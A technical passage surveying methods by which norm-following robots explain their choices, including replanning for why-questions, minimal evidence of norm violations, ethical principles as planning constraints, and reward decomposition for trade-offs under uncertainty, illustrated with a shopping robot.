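In the last case, the alternative may be worse than the actual plan or tie with it. The algorithm doesn't handle a better alternative, because Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot carried out an optimal plan. But a robot whose planner ran out of time might have carried out a suboptimal plan, and step 3 could then find a better one. Software for such a robot should check for this and have the robot admit that it could have done better.

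### Three questions about the shopping trip

The robot's actual trajectory has four states. At time 0 it is in the shop with nothing in its hands, at time 1 it is holding the glasses, at time 2 it has bought them, and at time 3 it is outside.

Suppose the owner asks, "Why didn't you buy everything?" The premise is that there is some item the robot never bought:

∃x □ ¬bought(x)

∃x means "for at least one item x". The premise is true because of the watch. To make it false, the robot would have to buy both items. Step 2 ignores T but still finds no trajectory in which the robot does this, since stealing an item doesn't count as buying it. The robot replies that it was impossible to buy everything. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm does not look for the reason. To add that it was 30 euros short, the robot would need one of the methods for finding the facts behind a conflict.

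For "Why did you buy the glasses?", φ is ◇ bought(glasses). The robot could have avoided this, so the algorithm reaches step 3 and adds □ ¬bought(glasses) at priority 2. The best remaining plan, buying the watch, ties with the actual plan. In the 2019 system by Kasenberg and colleagues, the robot answers that it could have avoided buying the glasses without breaking more important rules.

The third question, "Why didn't you leave with everything?", sounds like the first but allows for theft. The premise is that there is some item the robot never left with:

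∃x □ ¬(leftStore ∧ holding(x))

Step 3 adds the opposite of this, "leave with both items", at priority 2. The planner's ranking then looks like this, best first:

| Plan | Cost at priority 2 | Cost at priority 1 | Cost at priority 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy one item, take the other unpaid | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Take both unpaid | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Buy either item and leave | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Leave with nothing | 1 | 0 | 2 |

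The best alternative is to steal one item and pay for the other. Step 4 compares this plan with the actual one without the priority 2 column. The actual plan wins because it has a cost of 0 at priority 1, while the alternative has a cost of 1. The alternative would have satisfied both G and W, but priority 0 is not considered because priority 1 already decides the comparison.

The 2020 paper's formula for this question, given in its table of examples, has "for all x" (∀x) where it needs "for at least one x", and anyone implementing the paper should correct it. With ∀x, the premise would be that the robot left with none of the items. That is false, so the algorithm would stop at step 1 and the robot would reply that it had left with the glasses.

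The algorithm stores the alternative trajectory and the norms it breaks, so the robot can answer follow-up questions without planning again. *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) gives examples of three such questions, which ask how the robot would have carried out the alternative, what rules it would have broken, and how that would have been worse. To answer the third, the 2019 system lists only enough of the alternative's violations to outweigh those of the actual plan. Suppose the robot had only 40 euros and went home with nothing. It could have brought home both items only by stealing both, but one theft outweighs two missing items, so the robot needs to mention only one theft.

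The software that translates English questions into formulas accepts fewer questions than the algorithm does. The software handles only a single "always" or "eventually" applied to simple facts joined by "and". The question "Why did you stay in the shop until you had paid?" needs the "until" operator. The algorithm could answer it, but the owner would have to write the formula by hand.

### Minimal evidence

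When the robot says that a plan breaks a norm, the owner may want proof. Kasenberg and colleagues define minimal evidence as the smallest set of facts about a trajectory that proves it breaks the norm, whatever else was true at the time. Each fact consists of a time step and a simple statement or its negation. For a trajectory τ and a norm φ, the evidence is

E\* is a smallest set of facts such that all of them are true of the trajectory τ, and every trajectory of which they are all true breaks φ.

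In the published version of the theft, the robot picks up the glasses, picks up the watch, buys the watch and leaves. It is therefore outside at time 4, and three facts prove that it broke T:

(4, leftStore), (4, holding(glasses)), (4, ¬bought(glasses))

It takes four facts to prove that the actual trip broke W:

(0, ¬holding(watch)), (1, ¬holding(watch)), (2, ¬holding(watch)), (3, ¬holding(watch))

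A theft happens at a particular moment, but showing that the robot never reached a goal requires evidence from every moment of the trip. The times in the paper's table are slightly off. The table puts the theft at time 3, when the robot is still in the shop and has just paid for the watch. It also omits time 3 from the evidence about the watch, so that evidence doesn't rule out the robot walking out with the watch.

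Several sets of facts may be equally small. At each of times 0, 1 and 2, "the robot had not left the store" would work just as well as "the robot was not holding the watch", so eight sets of four facts prove the violation of W. The software can choose whichever set is easiest to put into words.

The definition assumes a listener who understands the norm perfectly but knows nothing about the trip or how shops work. Most owners know that the robot leaves only once, at the end, so they need only the last of the four facts, that the robot was not holding the watch when it left. Kasenberg and colleagues leave adapting the evidence to the listener's knowledge for future work. Their system computed the evidence but did not use it in its replies.

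### Sufficient reasons and minimal changes

Minimal evidence is a special case of a more general idea. *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (Fionda, Ielo and Ricca, 2026) defines two ways to explain why a finite record of events violates a formula. A sufficient reason is a set of facts that guarantees the violation however the rest of the record varies. A minimal change is a set of facts that, if all reversed, would have made the record satisfy the formula. Neither set may contain unnecessary facts.

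Their example is a delivery robot with two rules. Every request must eventually lead to a delivery, and whenever the battery is low, the robot must charge at the very next moment. The record covers two moments, 0 and 1. A request arrives at each, the battery is low at moment 1, and the robot never delivers or charges. There are three sufficient reasons for the violation:

- The battery was low at moment 1.
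- A request arrived at moment 1, and the robot did not deliver then.
- A request arrived at moment 0, and the robot did not deliver at either moment.

The low battery is enough by itself because the record ends there, leaving no next moment in which to charge. There are also three minimal changes:

- The robot delivers at moment 1, and the battery is not low then.
- The robot delivers at moment 0, and at moment 1 there is no request and the battery is not low.
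- There are no requests, and the battery is not low at moment 1.

Fionda and colleagues give the first reason and the second change, and the others follow from their definitions. Each minimal change reverses at least one fact from every sufficient reason. The same duality links correction sets to conflict sets, so similar software can find both.

All three changes count as minimal because none contains a superfluous fact, even though the first involves two facts and the others three. Kasenberg and colleagues use a stricter standard that requires the fewest facts overall. Under that standard, the evidence in this example would be the low battery. The low battery proves that the robot broke its instructions, but a customer waiting for a parcel would learn nothing about the parcel. This problem arises because the example joins both rules into one formula. Kasenberg and colleagues avoid it by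 computing separate evidence for each norm.

A minimal change to the record may produce one that the robot had no way to bring about. For the shopping trip, the smallest change that would satisfy W is for the robot to have been holding the watch at time 3, but this doesn't show how the robot could have got it. The robot had only 20 euros left after paying for the glasses, so it could only have stolen the watch. Replanning avoids this problem because every alternative it produces is a sequence of actions that the robot could have taken.

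Fionda and colleagues tested whether the explanations were practical to compute on 3,422 problems built from six logs of real processes, one of them about sepsis. Given ten seconds per problem, their program listed every explanation for about 30% of the problems. It found the first sufficient reason in 0.09 seconds on average and the first minimal change in about one second. In the problems it finished, the median sufficient reason had four to six facts, depending on the log, and the median minimal change had 12 to 20. A robot could therefore give one proof of a violation during a conversation, but a full account of what would have had to change is often too long to say aloud.

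The number of minimal changes can also grow exponentially. Suppose a record breaks *N* rules of the form "whenever *a* happens, *b* must happen next". There are only *N* sufficient reasons, with two facts each. But each violation can be repaired in two ways, by removing *a* or adding *b*, so there are 2ᴺ minimal changes.

### Restricting the planning model

The 2021 system by Krarup and colleagues also answers why-questions by replanning, but it builds the question into the planning model as a constraint instead of adding a norm. If Π is the planning model and φ is the constraint taken from the user's question, they write the restricted model as Π × φ. Every plan for Π × φ is also a plan for Π that satisfies φ.

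To forbid an action, the software adds a fact, "not yet done", which is true at the start and becomes false if the robot performs the action. It requires this fact to be true at the end. To force an action, it adds a fact that only this action can make true and includes it in the goal. Other restrictions set the order of actions or confine them to a time window. An unmodified standard planner can solve the new model, so the software can use the planner that the user already trusts. The software checks the resulting plan against the original model, then shows the two plans side by side and highlights the differences.

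In the running example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry deliver two pallets in about 20 minutes. Tom prepares shelf 1 and then moves to shelf 2, where it has nothing to do. A user might ask why Tom makes this move. When the software forbids it, the best plan it finds takes about 23.5 minutes. Tom now blocks Jerry's way at shelf 1, so Jerry cannot deliver the second pallet and Tom has to fetch it instead. This comparison explains the move without describing how the planner searched.

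Sometimes the new plan follows the user's suggestion but misses its point. If the user asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4, the planner adds a detour in which he prepares it but nobody uses it. The algorithm by Kasenberg and colleagues has the same weakness. If the owner asks "Why didn't you pick up the watch?", one of the best alternatives is to pick it up, put it back and buy the glasses as before. This breaks only W, so it ties with the actual plan.

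Krarup and colleagues offer a stricter restriction that requires the forced action to contribute to a goal, but they admit that this doesn't fully solve the problem. In the resulting warehouse plan, Tom puts a pallet down on shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again, so the plan technically makes use of the shelf. Asking about outcomes, such as "Why didn't you bring the watch?", serves an owner better than asking about single actions.

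The user can also keep adding constraints. If the shopping robot's owner rules out the glasses and then the watch too, the best plan is to leave with nothing, at a cost of 2 instead of 1. The higher cost explains why the robot didn't just keep the money, which the owner may have wondered all along. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* uses the same kind of repeated questioning, in which users can ask, for instance, why a plan isn't shorter or why it doesn't use some action less often.

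Unlike Kasenberg and colleagues, Krarup and colleagues don't assume that the original plan was the best one, so a user may discover a better plan and adopt it. But their system answers only seven fixed types of question about actions, whereas the temporal-logic algorithm accepts almost any statement about a trajectory. However, Krarup and colleagues warn that planning models with built-in temporal-logic constraints can scale too poorly for a live conversation. Their system also doesn't explain why a restricted model has no plan, so the robot would again need a conflict set.

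### Ethical principles as constraints

A constraint can also express an ethical principle. Krarup, Lindner and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations*, give every action and every fact a moral value, which is negative for bad ones. They then define three principles and a way to build each into the planning model:

| Principle | A plan is permissible if | Change to the model |
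|---|---|---|
| Deontology | It contains no inherently bad action | Delete the bad actions |
| Utilitarianism | No reachable final state has a higher total value | Make the best reachable state the goal |
| Do no harm | Its actions cause no bad fact that is true at the end | Record which bad facts the actions cause, and forbid ending with any of them |

*Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) calls an evaluation local if it considers only what the agent did and global if it also considers what the agent could have done instead. By this distinction, deontology and do-no-harm are local, and utilitarianism is global. Global principles tend to need more computation. The software by Krarup and colleagues finds the best reachable state by trying combinations of facts in order of value, and *n* facts give up to 2ⁿ combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023)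 reports a result by Lindner and others that checking a plan against utilitarianism is PSPACE-complete. Checking it against principles based on avoiding harm is co-NP-complete, which computer scientists generally believe is easier.

The shopping robot shows that a verdict can depend heavily on how the designer describes the actions. Neither picking something up nor leaving a shop is inherently bad, so if these are the actions in the model, deontology permits theft. The wrong lies in picking something up and then leaving without paying. A temporal-logic norm such as T captures this directly. Do-no-harm captures it too, provided the designer lists "the glasses are stolen" as a bad fact that leaving can cause.

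To explain a verdict, the software looks for sufficient and necessary reasons. Suppose the robot takes both items without paying. Stealing the glasses is a sufficient reason for the do-no-harm principle to forbid the plan, and so is stealing the watch. If the robot mentioned only the glasses, the owner might conclude that paying for them would have made the plan acceptable. The necessary reason consists of both thefts, because the robot would have to avoid both for the principle to permit the plan. Krarup and colleagues compute a necessary reason as a minimal set that includes at least one element of every sufficient reason. This is again the duality between conflicts and corrections. In *Towards Contrastive Explanations for Comparing the Ethics of Plans* (2020), a forerunner of this work, one plan is wrong only because it involves lying, so the badness of lying is both a sufficient and a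 necessary reason.

Krarup and colleagues illustrate the method with the trolley problem. A train is about to hit five people. A conductor can pull a lever to send it down another track, where it will kill one person. The deaths of the five have a value of −5 and their survival +5, while the death of the one has a value of −1 and that person's survival +1. Pulling the lever and refraining both have a value of 0 as actions. If the conductor refrains, the final state is worth −5 + 1 = −4. If the conductor pulls the lever, it is worth 5 − 1 = 4. The three principles give three different verdicts:

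| Principle | Refrain | Pull the lever |
|---|---|---|
| Deontology | Permissible, as refraining is not inherently bad | Permissible, as pulling a lever is not inherently bad |
| Utilitarianism | Impermissible, as −4 is less than 4 | Permissible, as 4 is the best reachable value |
| Do no harm | Permissible, as no action causes the five deaths | Impermissible, as pulling the lever causes one death |

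Suppose the conductor's planning system follows do-no-harm and recommends refraining. The conductor asks why it did not recommend pulling the lever. The software searches for a plan that includes pulling the lever and satisfies the do-no-harm constraint, but finds none. It then drops the constraint, plans again and reports why the new plan is impermissible. It explains that refraining is permissible because it does not cause the five deaths, while pulling the lever is impermissible because it causes the one person's death.

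The conductor can then repeat the question and choose utilitarianism. In the published example, the new explanation still uses do-no-harm for refraining but uses utilitarianism for pulling the lever, so it labels both permissible. A conductor could easily conclude that the two options are morally equal, but neither principle implies this, and under utilitarianism refraining is impermissible. A comparison should judge both plans by the same principle, or at least give the verdict of both principles on each plan.

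Explanations based on ethical principles suit people who want to know what kind of reasoning a robot uses. They are less useful when every available plan causes some harm. Do-no-harm then rules out all the plans and gives no reason to choose one over another. Utilitarianism can still rank the outcomes, but measuring them on a single scale can lead to additive fallacies. Ranking plans by priority and violation cost avoids both problems.

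### Limits of the comparison

The algorithm by Kasenberg and colleagues works only in a deterministic world. If the shop might sell out of watches while the robot is choosing, "buy the watch" could lead to several trajectories, so the robot has no single alternative to describe.

Computing time is a more immediate obstacle, because the planner already scales badly with the number of norms. Answering a why-question can require running the planner twice more, the second time with one more norm than in the original search. Kasenberg and colleagues call their planner "impractical for nontrivial domains" on a conference poster about the algorithm. Faster planners and storing the results of the original search would help, but a household robot with dozens of norms would probably have to limit its search to the norms relevant to the question.

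The comparison also depends on the accuracy of the robot's model of the world. In the earlier example of the faulty card reader, the robot would wrongly conclude in step 2 that it could not have bought both items. The alternatives it describes may be wrong in the same way, since nobody has tried them.

Finally, the owner sees only one alternative even when several are equally good. In the published example, the robot bought the glasses, but the alternative it gives for leaving with everything is to buy the watch and steal the glasses. Buying the glasses and stealing the watch has the same violation cost and would be easier to follow, because it differs from the actual trip only in the theft. Kasenberg and colleagues mention that a designer can make the planner favour shorter trajectories by adding that preference below all the norms. A designer could break ties between alternatives the same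 way, by adding a preference for trajectories that resemble the actual one.

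## Explaining trade-offs between uncertain violations

When outcomes are uncertain, the robot has no single alternative trajectory to describe. Suppose it has picked up the glasses and can pay either in a cashier's queue or at a self-checkout machine that sometimes fails to register an item. At self-checkout, the robot might pay and get home on time, be late, or walk out with unpaid glasses. The planner therefore chooses between policies, which give an action for every state the robot might reach, by comparing their expected violation costs.

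In this example, unlike the earlier one, all three norms share one priority, so the robot can trade them against each other:

| Norm | Weight | Chance of violation in the queue | Chance of violation at self-checkout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing unpaid | 10 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Get home on time | 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Don't block other customers | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The expected penalty for the queue is 10 × 0 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.3 = 1.3. For self-checkout it is 10 × 0.1 + 2 × 0.1 + 1 × 0.4 = 1.6, so the robot joins the queue.

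If the three violations are independent, the most likely result of using self-checkout is that the robot breaks no norm (49%). An owner who saw only that trajectory would think the robot had risked being late for no reason. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition* (Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar objection to an earlier method by van der Waa and others, which compares the most likely trajectory under the robot's policy with the most likely one under a policy the user expected. Here the comparison would leave out the 10% risk of an unpaid item, which decided the robot's choice.

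### Bad luck and bad choices

Suppose the queue moves slowly, so the robot gets in people's way and comes home late. It has broken two norms, for a total penalty of 3, when it might have broken none at self-checkout. The owner may well be annoyed, but the queue was the better choice given what the robot knew.

Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give a formula that separates the two. It comes from reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. If G is the total reward on one trajectory, then

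G = V(s₀) + Σₜ γᵗ (Aₜ + γBₜ)

V(s₀) is the total that the policy earns on average from the starting state. Aₜ is the amount by which the action at step t changed the expected total, and Bₜ is the amount by which the chance event after it did. The discount factor γ gives later rewards less weight. With costs in place of rewards and no discounting, two possible trips break down as follows, measured against a policy of queueing:

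| Trip | Actual cost | Expected cost | Effect of the choice | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queues, blocks others and is late | 3 | 1.3 | 0 | +1.7 |
| Uses self-checkout and breaks nothing | 0 | 1.3 | +0.3 | −1.6 |

The second trip turned out better although the choice was worse. Pan and Schölkopf use the formula to make learning more efficient, but separating luck from choice in the same way could also help a robot explain its choices to its owner. After the first trip, the robot can say that it was unlucky and would join the queue again.

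That answer is only as accurate as the robot's probability estimates. If the queue actually makes the robot late nine times in ten, the lateness it reports as bad luck is mostly the result of a poor estimate. A single trip isn't enough to detect this error, so the robot should record how often its predictions come true.

The robot should also explain its choice by how serious it expected each violation to be at the time. After each step, Kasenberg and Scheutz's vacuum-cleaning robot reconsiders which norms to count as suspended at earlier steps, in light of what has happened since. This helps it plan its next action, but an explanation based on the revised history could attribute to the robot a decision it had not yet made when it acted.

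### One expected cost per norm

Totals of 1.3 and 1.6 show which option the planner preferred, but not which norms made the difference. Reward decomposition keeps a separate expected value for each type of reward. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, proposed using it for explanations. Let Q_c(s, a) be the expected total reward of type c if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The usual value of the action is the sum of these parts:

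Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

To explain why the agent preferred action a₁ to action a₂, the software subtracts one set of values from the other:

Δ_c(s, a₁, a₂) = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

A positive difference is an advantage of a₁, and a negative one is a disadvantage. Juozapaitis and colleagues call the full list a reward difference explanation and display it as a bar chart.

For norms, each part is an expected cost, so the subtraction runs the other way, and an advantage is a cost that the chosen option avoids:

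| Norm | Cost in the queue | Cost at self-checkout | Advantage of the queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave with nothing unpaid | 0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| Get home on time | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| Don't block other customers | 0.3 | 0.4 | +0.1 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.6 | +0.3 |

Such a table can surprise the people who built the system. Juozapaitis and colleagues trained software to land a simulated spacecraft, with a large penalty for crashing and small "shaping rewards" to make learning easier, such as one for getting closer to the landing pad. Near the ground, where avoiding a crash should have mattered most, the shaping rewards for speed and distance almost entirely determined the software's choices. An observer would have assumed that the crash penalty made the landings careful. A designer could make the same mistake about a robot that seems to be avoiding theft.

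### The fewest advantages that settle the choice

With a dozen norms, the full list of differences would be too long for most owners. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it to a minimal sufficient explanation, which contains the fewest advantages that outweigh all the disadvantages together. Writing Δᵢ for the chosen option's advantage on norm i, the total disadvantage is

d = Σ |Δᵢ|, summed over the norms with Δᵢ < 0.

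The positive part of the explanation is then

MSX⁺ = a smallest set M of norms for which Σ Δᵢ > d, summed over M.

The software can find this set by adding advantages from the largest down until their sum exceeds d.

A listener may wonder why the explanation needs all of those advantages. The negative part answers this with the fewest disadvantages that would defeat the set if it lost its smallest member. Let v be the sum of the advantages in MSX⁺ without the smallest one. Then

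MSX⁻ = a smallest set M of disadvantages for which Σ |Δᵢ| > v, summed over M.

Suppose a choice has advantages of 5, 3 and 1 and disadvantages of 4, 2 and 0.5. The disadvantages total 6.5, so the advantages of 5 and 3 are together enough to outweigh them. The disadvantages of 4 and 2 are enough to show why the 3 is needed, since they total 6 and would outweigh the 5 alone. The explanation therefore includes only these four of the six differences.

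At the checkout, d is 0.8. The advantage of 1.0 on the unpaid-item norm alone exceeds d, so MSX⁺ contains only that norm, and MSX⁻ contains only lateness. The robot can say that it accepted a higher risk of being late to avoid the risk of leaving with something unpaid. It doesn't need to mention blocking other customers, although the two options differ on that norm too. The filter described earlier would have kept that norm, because it drops only norms that both plans keep or both break.

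If the chosen option is at least as good on every norm, Juozapaitis and colleagues treat both sets as empty, although their formula, read strictly, would still require one advantage. The robot should then say only that its choice was no worse on any norm.

### The weight at which the choice changes

An explanation that cites the unpaid-item norm doesn't show the owner how heavily the robot had to weigh it to choose the queue. If w is the weight of that norm, the queue is better when 0.1w + 0.1 > 0.8, or w > 7. At exactly 7, both options have a weighted total of 1.3, and below 7 the robot would use self-checkout.

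This break-even weight lets owners compare the robot's judgement with their own. An owner who considers an unpaid item five times as bad as blocking other customers would have wanted the robot to use self-checkout, while one who considers it twenty times as bad would agree with the robot. An engineer can also test whether the robot's choice changes at the break-even weight by adjusting the weight and planning again.

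The choice also changes if the weight of lateness rises above 2.75. No weight for blocking other customers would change it, because the robot would choose the queue even if that weight were zero.

Changing a norm's weight can change the minimal sufficient explanation without changing the robot's choice. If the unpaid-item norm had a weight of 7.5, the robot would still queue, but queueing's advantage on that norm would be only 0.75, too little to outweigh the 0.8 against queueing. The explanation would also have to include the 0.1 advantage on the norm against blocking others. When a decision is close, even the norm with the lowest weight may be needed to explain it.

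### When one norm has strict priority

If the norm against leaving with unpaid items outranked the other two, as T does in the original example, the planner would compare only the risks of breaking that norm, which are 0 for the queue and 0.1 for self-checkout. It would choose the queue, even if self-checkout had a one-in-a-million risk and the queue always made the robot late. The robot would have no break-even weight to report and would only need to say that the queue had the lower risk of leaving with something unpaid.

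This simplicity causes a problem when outcomes are uncertain. Two options rarely have exactly the same risk of breaking the top norm, so that norm will decide almost everything, often by a margin too small to matter. The problem is worse when the robot has learned its estimates. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, describes a taxi that learns one value for expected norm violations and another for its task, then considers the task only among the actions with the fewest expected violations. If learning has not quite finished, two equivalent actions may have values of 0.999 and 0.998, and strict ordering discards one of them because of this estimation error.

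Alcaraz's remedy is to have the taxi keep every action whose expected violations are within a margin δ of the lowest available, then choose the one with the highest reward. In one example, three actions have 0, 0.2 and 1 expected violations and rewards of 10, 15 and 20. Strict ordering selects the first action. With δ = 0.3, the second action is also allowed, and it is chosen because its reward is higher.

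A tolerance makes contrastive explanations harder, because the result of comparing two options can depend on a third. Suppose the shop also let customers pay by phone, and the robot tolerated a difference of 0.15 in the risk of an unpaid item:

| Option | Risk of an unpaid item | Cost on the other norms |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | 0 | 1.3 |
| Self-checkout | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Phone | 0.2 | 0.3 |

The lowest risk is 0, so the robot rules out the phone and chooses self-checkout. If the queue were closed, the lowest risk would be 0.1, so the robot would no longer rule out the phone and would choose it. An accurate answer to "Why self-checkout rather than the phone?" therefore has to mention the queue, although the owner didn't ask about it.

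Norm-guided reinforcement learning has treated compliance as a separate objective for some years, for instance in *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022). Explanations are a more recent addition. *Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a simulated taxi that turns west towards a shelter during a hurricane, although its passenger wants to go east to a hotel. Software counts the norms that each possible move would break and keeps the moves that break the fewest. East, west and north tie, so the software compares the values behind the broken norms. It then generates the explanation that west serves safety at the expense of duty, that east and north do the reverse, and that safety ranks higher.

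Enforcing these norms stopped the taxi from driving away from safety in emergencies, which it had previously done about seven times per episode. But the share of passengers it delivered fell from 98% to 55%, in many cases because it spent too long waiting somewhere safe.

The explanations cover only the violations that a move causes immediately. Neufeld and van Berkel leave for future work the case where an agent breaks a norm now to avoid breaking more later. Reward decomposition could help, since an expected cost for each norm includes later violations.

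### Showing what the robot gave up

Reward decomposition compares single actions. Sukkerd, Simmons and Garlan (2020), in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning*, compare whole policies, and their software picks the alternatives itself. Their example is a delivery robot that tries to minimise travel time, collisions and intrusions into private areas. For each of these concerns, the software does the following:

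1. Set a target that improves on the chosen policy by a minimum amount.
2. Search for the policy that meets the target at the lowest cost on the other concerns.
3. If there is one, report what it would gain and what it would lose.

These alternatives are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy is better on one concern without being worse on another. If no alternative improves a concern, the robot says that its plan is already the best possible for that concern. The minimum improvement matters because the user would learn nothing about the trade-off from a route that is two seconds faster. Sukkerd and colleagues treat this minimum as flexible, so the search can still return a useful alternative that narrowly misses it.

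The robot puts each comparison into a fixed template. At the checkout, it would say roughly: "I could have reduced the chance of being late from 50% to 10% by using self-checkout. However, this would have raised the chance of leaving with something unpaid from 0% to 10%, and the chance of blocking others from 30% to 40%. I decided that getting home on time was not worth those risks." In an online experiment, such explanations helped people judge whether a plan suited a given set of preferences.

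The template gives gains and losses in their own units rather than as weighted costs, which is an advantage over a bar chart of differences. The queue's lead of 1.0 comes from a 10-point difference in risk and a weight of 10, but a 50-point difference and a weight of 2 would produce the same bar. An owner who disagrees needs to know whether to dispute the risk, which is a matter of fact, or the weight, which is a matter of priorities.

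Some concerns, such as intrusiveness, have no natural unit. Sukkerd and colleagues point out that an expected intrusiveness score of 4.5 would mean nothing to most people. Their robot instead reports the expected number of places where it will not intrude and the expected number where it will be somewhat intrusive. A robot could explain blocking other customers the same way, with expected counts of brief and long obstructions.

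More recent methods explain other aspects of a trade-off. *TREX* (Rajapakse, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) looks for the stretches of behaviour responsible for it. It groups similar stretches, trains new policies that each leave out one group, and measures how the rewards change. *Mind the Prompt* (2026) uses a language model to explain the Pareto-optimal solutions found by a task planner, adapting the tone and level of detail to the user. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) observes that research on learning with several objectives has mostly compared scores and neglected how the policies behave. Two policies with the same expected violations might look very different to an owner, for example if one causes delays in the morning and the other at night.

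### Parts that assume different futures

Evaluating each norm separately can mislead if the evaluations are based on different assumptions about what the robot will do next. Suppose the self-checkout machine misses an item. The robot can wait for an attendant and be late, or leave at once without paying for it. The software may calculate the risk of an unpaid item as if the robot will wait, but the risk of lateness as if it will leave. Self-checkout then appears to carry little risk of either violation, although no single policy avoids both.

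In a test by Juozapaitis and colleagues, an agent in a small grid world stood directly below a treasure chest but kept walking into a wall. It used an older algorithm called HRA, which learns a separate value estimate for each type of reward, as if that type were the only one that mattered. The estimate for gold was based on the agent going on to collect gold, and the estimate for treasure was based on it taking the treasure. Walking into the wall seemed to keep both options open, but taking the treasure ended the episode, so the agent could never have both.

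Juozapaitis and colleagues correct this by first finding the next action that is best overall:

a⁺ = the action a′ with the highest Σ_c Q_c(s′, a′)

The algorithm then moves every part Q_c(s, a) towards r_c + γQ_c(s′, a⁺), where r_c is the reward of type c just received and s′ is the next state. Because every part uses the same a⁺, they now all predict rewards for the same future actions. Juozapaitis and colleagues prove that the parts converge to the correct values when the software stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, but a network version came close to the correct values in the grid world.

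HRA's parts add up to the number the agent uses to choose, so an explanation based on them would be faithful to the choice but wrong about the consequences. An explanation can also be unfaithful to the choice if the robot chooses using a single total and designers add the parts afterwards. In *TalkToAgent* (2025), a language model rewrites the code of a reward function so that it returns each part separately. If the model leaves something out, the parts will not add up to the total behind the choice, so the software should compare their sum with that total before using them in an explanation.

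A planner that already has the probabilities can avoid both problems by holding the policy fixed and calculating its expected cost under each norm.

### What the robot does later

Even the correct parts of an explanation depend on what the robot does later. The 10% risk of an unpaid item at self-checkout, for example, assumes that the robot responds to a missed scan in a particular way. If the owner asks, "Couldn't you have used self-checkout and asked for help?", the robot has to check whether its planner considered calling an attendant. If it did, the expected cost of 1.6 already accounts for that option. If the model left that option out, the comparison may be wrong.

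One way to reveal such assumptions is to break down expected values by time. Ruggeri and colleagues write the value of an action as

Q(s, a) = Σₕ γʰ Oₕ(s, a)

where Oₕ is the expected outcome h steps later. If the outcome is an event, such as running out of fuel, then Oₕ is the probability that it happens at that step. In their test, a simulated taxi with 10 units of fuel would probably pick up its passenger after four or five steps and drop them off about five steps later. With 9 units, it would probably refuel first, which delayed the drop-off until at least step 23. A single expected value would hide this change of plan. Towers, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators*, similarly have an agent predict each of its next N rewards, to show when it expects them.

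Breaking values down by time also shows the effect of discounting. With the vacuum robot's discount factor of 0.99, a violation 69 steps away counts about half as much as one now, so the robot weighs a 10% risk of an immediate violation the same as a 20% risk of one 69 steps away. Kasenberg and Scheutz concede that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, so a robot that discounts them should not present the discounted values as plain risks.

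The break-even weight of 7 has a similar weakness, because calculating it requires assuming that the robot would use self-checkout in the same way whatever the weight. *Strategic Multi-Agent Learning for Interpretable Action Valuation of All Players in Football* (2026) makes the same point by describing a change of weights with learned values held fixed as a sensitivity analysis, not a new estimate under a new policy.

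Suppose the robot could save time at self-checkout by not checking the screen after each scan. The risk of an unpaid item would rise to 0.15, while the risk of lateness would fall to 0 and the risk of blocking others to 0.15. At a weight of 10, this careless method has a total weighted risk of 1.65, slightly more than the careful method. At a weight of 7.5, its total is about 1.28, which is lower than the queue's. As the weight falls, the robot's choice would therefore change at about 7.7, before the careful method matched the queue. To find the weight at which its choice changes, the robot has to plan again with different weights.

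### Violations that tend to happen together

A slow queue may make the robot late and also leave it standing in people's way. If the robot chooses using a plain weighted sum, this correlation doesn't affect its choice. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for such sums, averaging the outcomes and then applying the weights gives the same result as applying the weights first.

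The correlation can still matter to the owner. If lateness and blocking others are independent, the queue gives the robot a 35% chance of breaking no norm. If the robot blocks others only when it is also late, the chance is 50%. The expected cost is 1.3 in both cases, so an owner who hopes for a trip without violations can't work out how likely that is from the costs of the separate norms.

Correlation between violations can change the robot's choice if committing both is worse than the sum of their weights. Suppose being late and blocking others on the same trip carries an extra penalty of 2. If the violations are independent at both checkouts, the total expected penalty is 1.6 for the queue and 1.68 for self-checkout, so the robot still queues. But if the robot blocks others in the queue only when it is also late, the queue's total rises to 1.9, and the robot chooses self-checkout.

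The extra penalty can't be attributed to either norm alone. *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026) shows the same effect for a score that multiplies two objectives instead of adding them. The expected score equals the score of the average outcome plus the covariance of the objectives, a measure of how much they vary together. A simple solution for the shopping robot is to make the combination a fourth norm with its own weight. The total penalty is then a sum over the norms again, and the robot can mention the combination in its explanation.

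Unless a plain weighted sum is used, it also matters whether the owner cares about the average or about one particular trip. In Mertens and colleagues' examples, a company that processes thousands of videos can judge its system by average performance, whereas a patient will undergo a treatment only once. Similarly, an owner who sends the robot shopping every day may be content with a low average delay, but someone waiting for the glasses before catching a train has reason to care about the worst delays.

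### Whether to state the probabilities

Ruggeri and colleagues argue that people find the probabilities of future events particularly easy to interpret. Stating these probabilities also shows people what the robot assumed. For example, an owner who hears that the self-checkout machine misses one item in ten may know that the shop has since replaced the machine.

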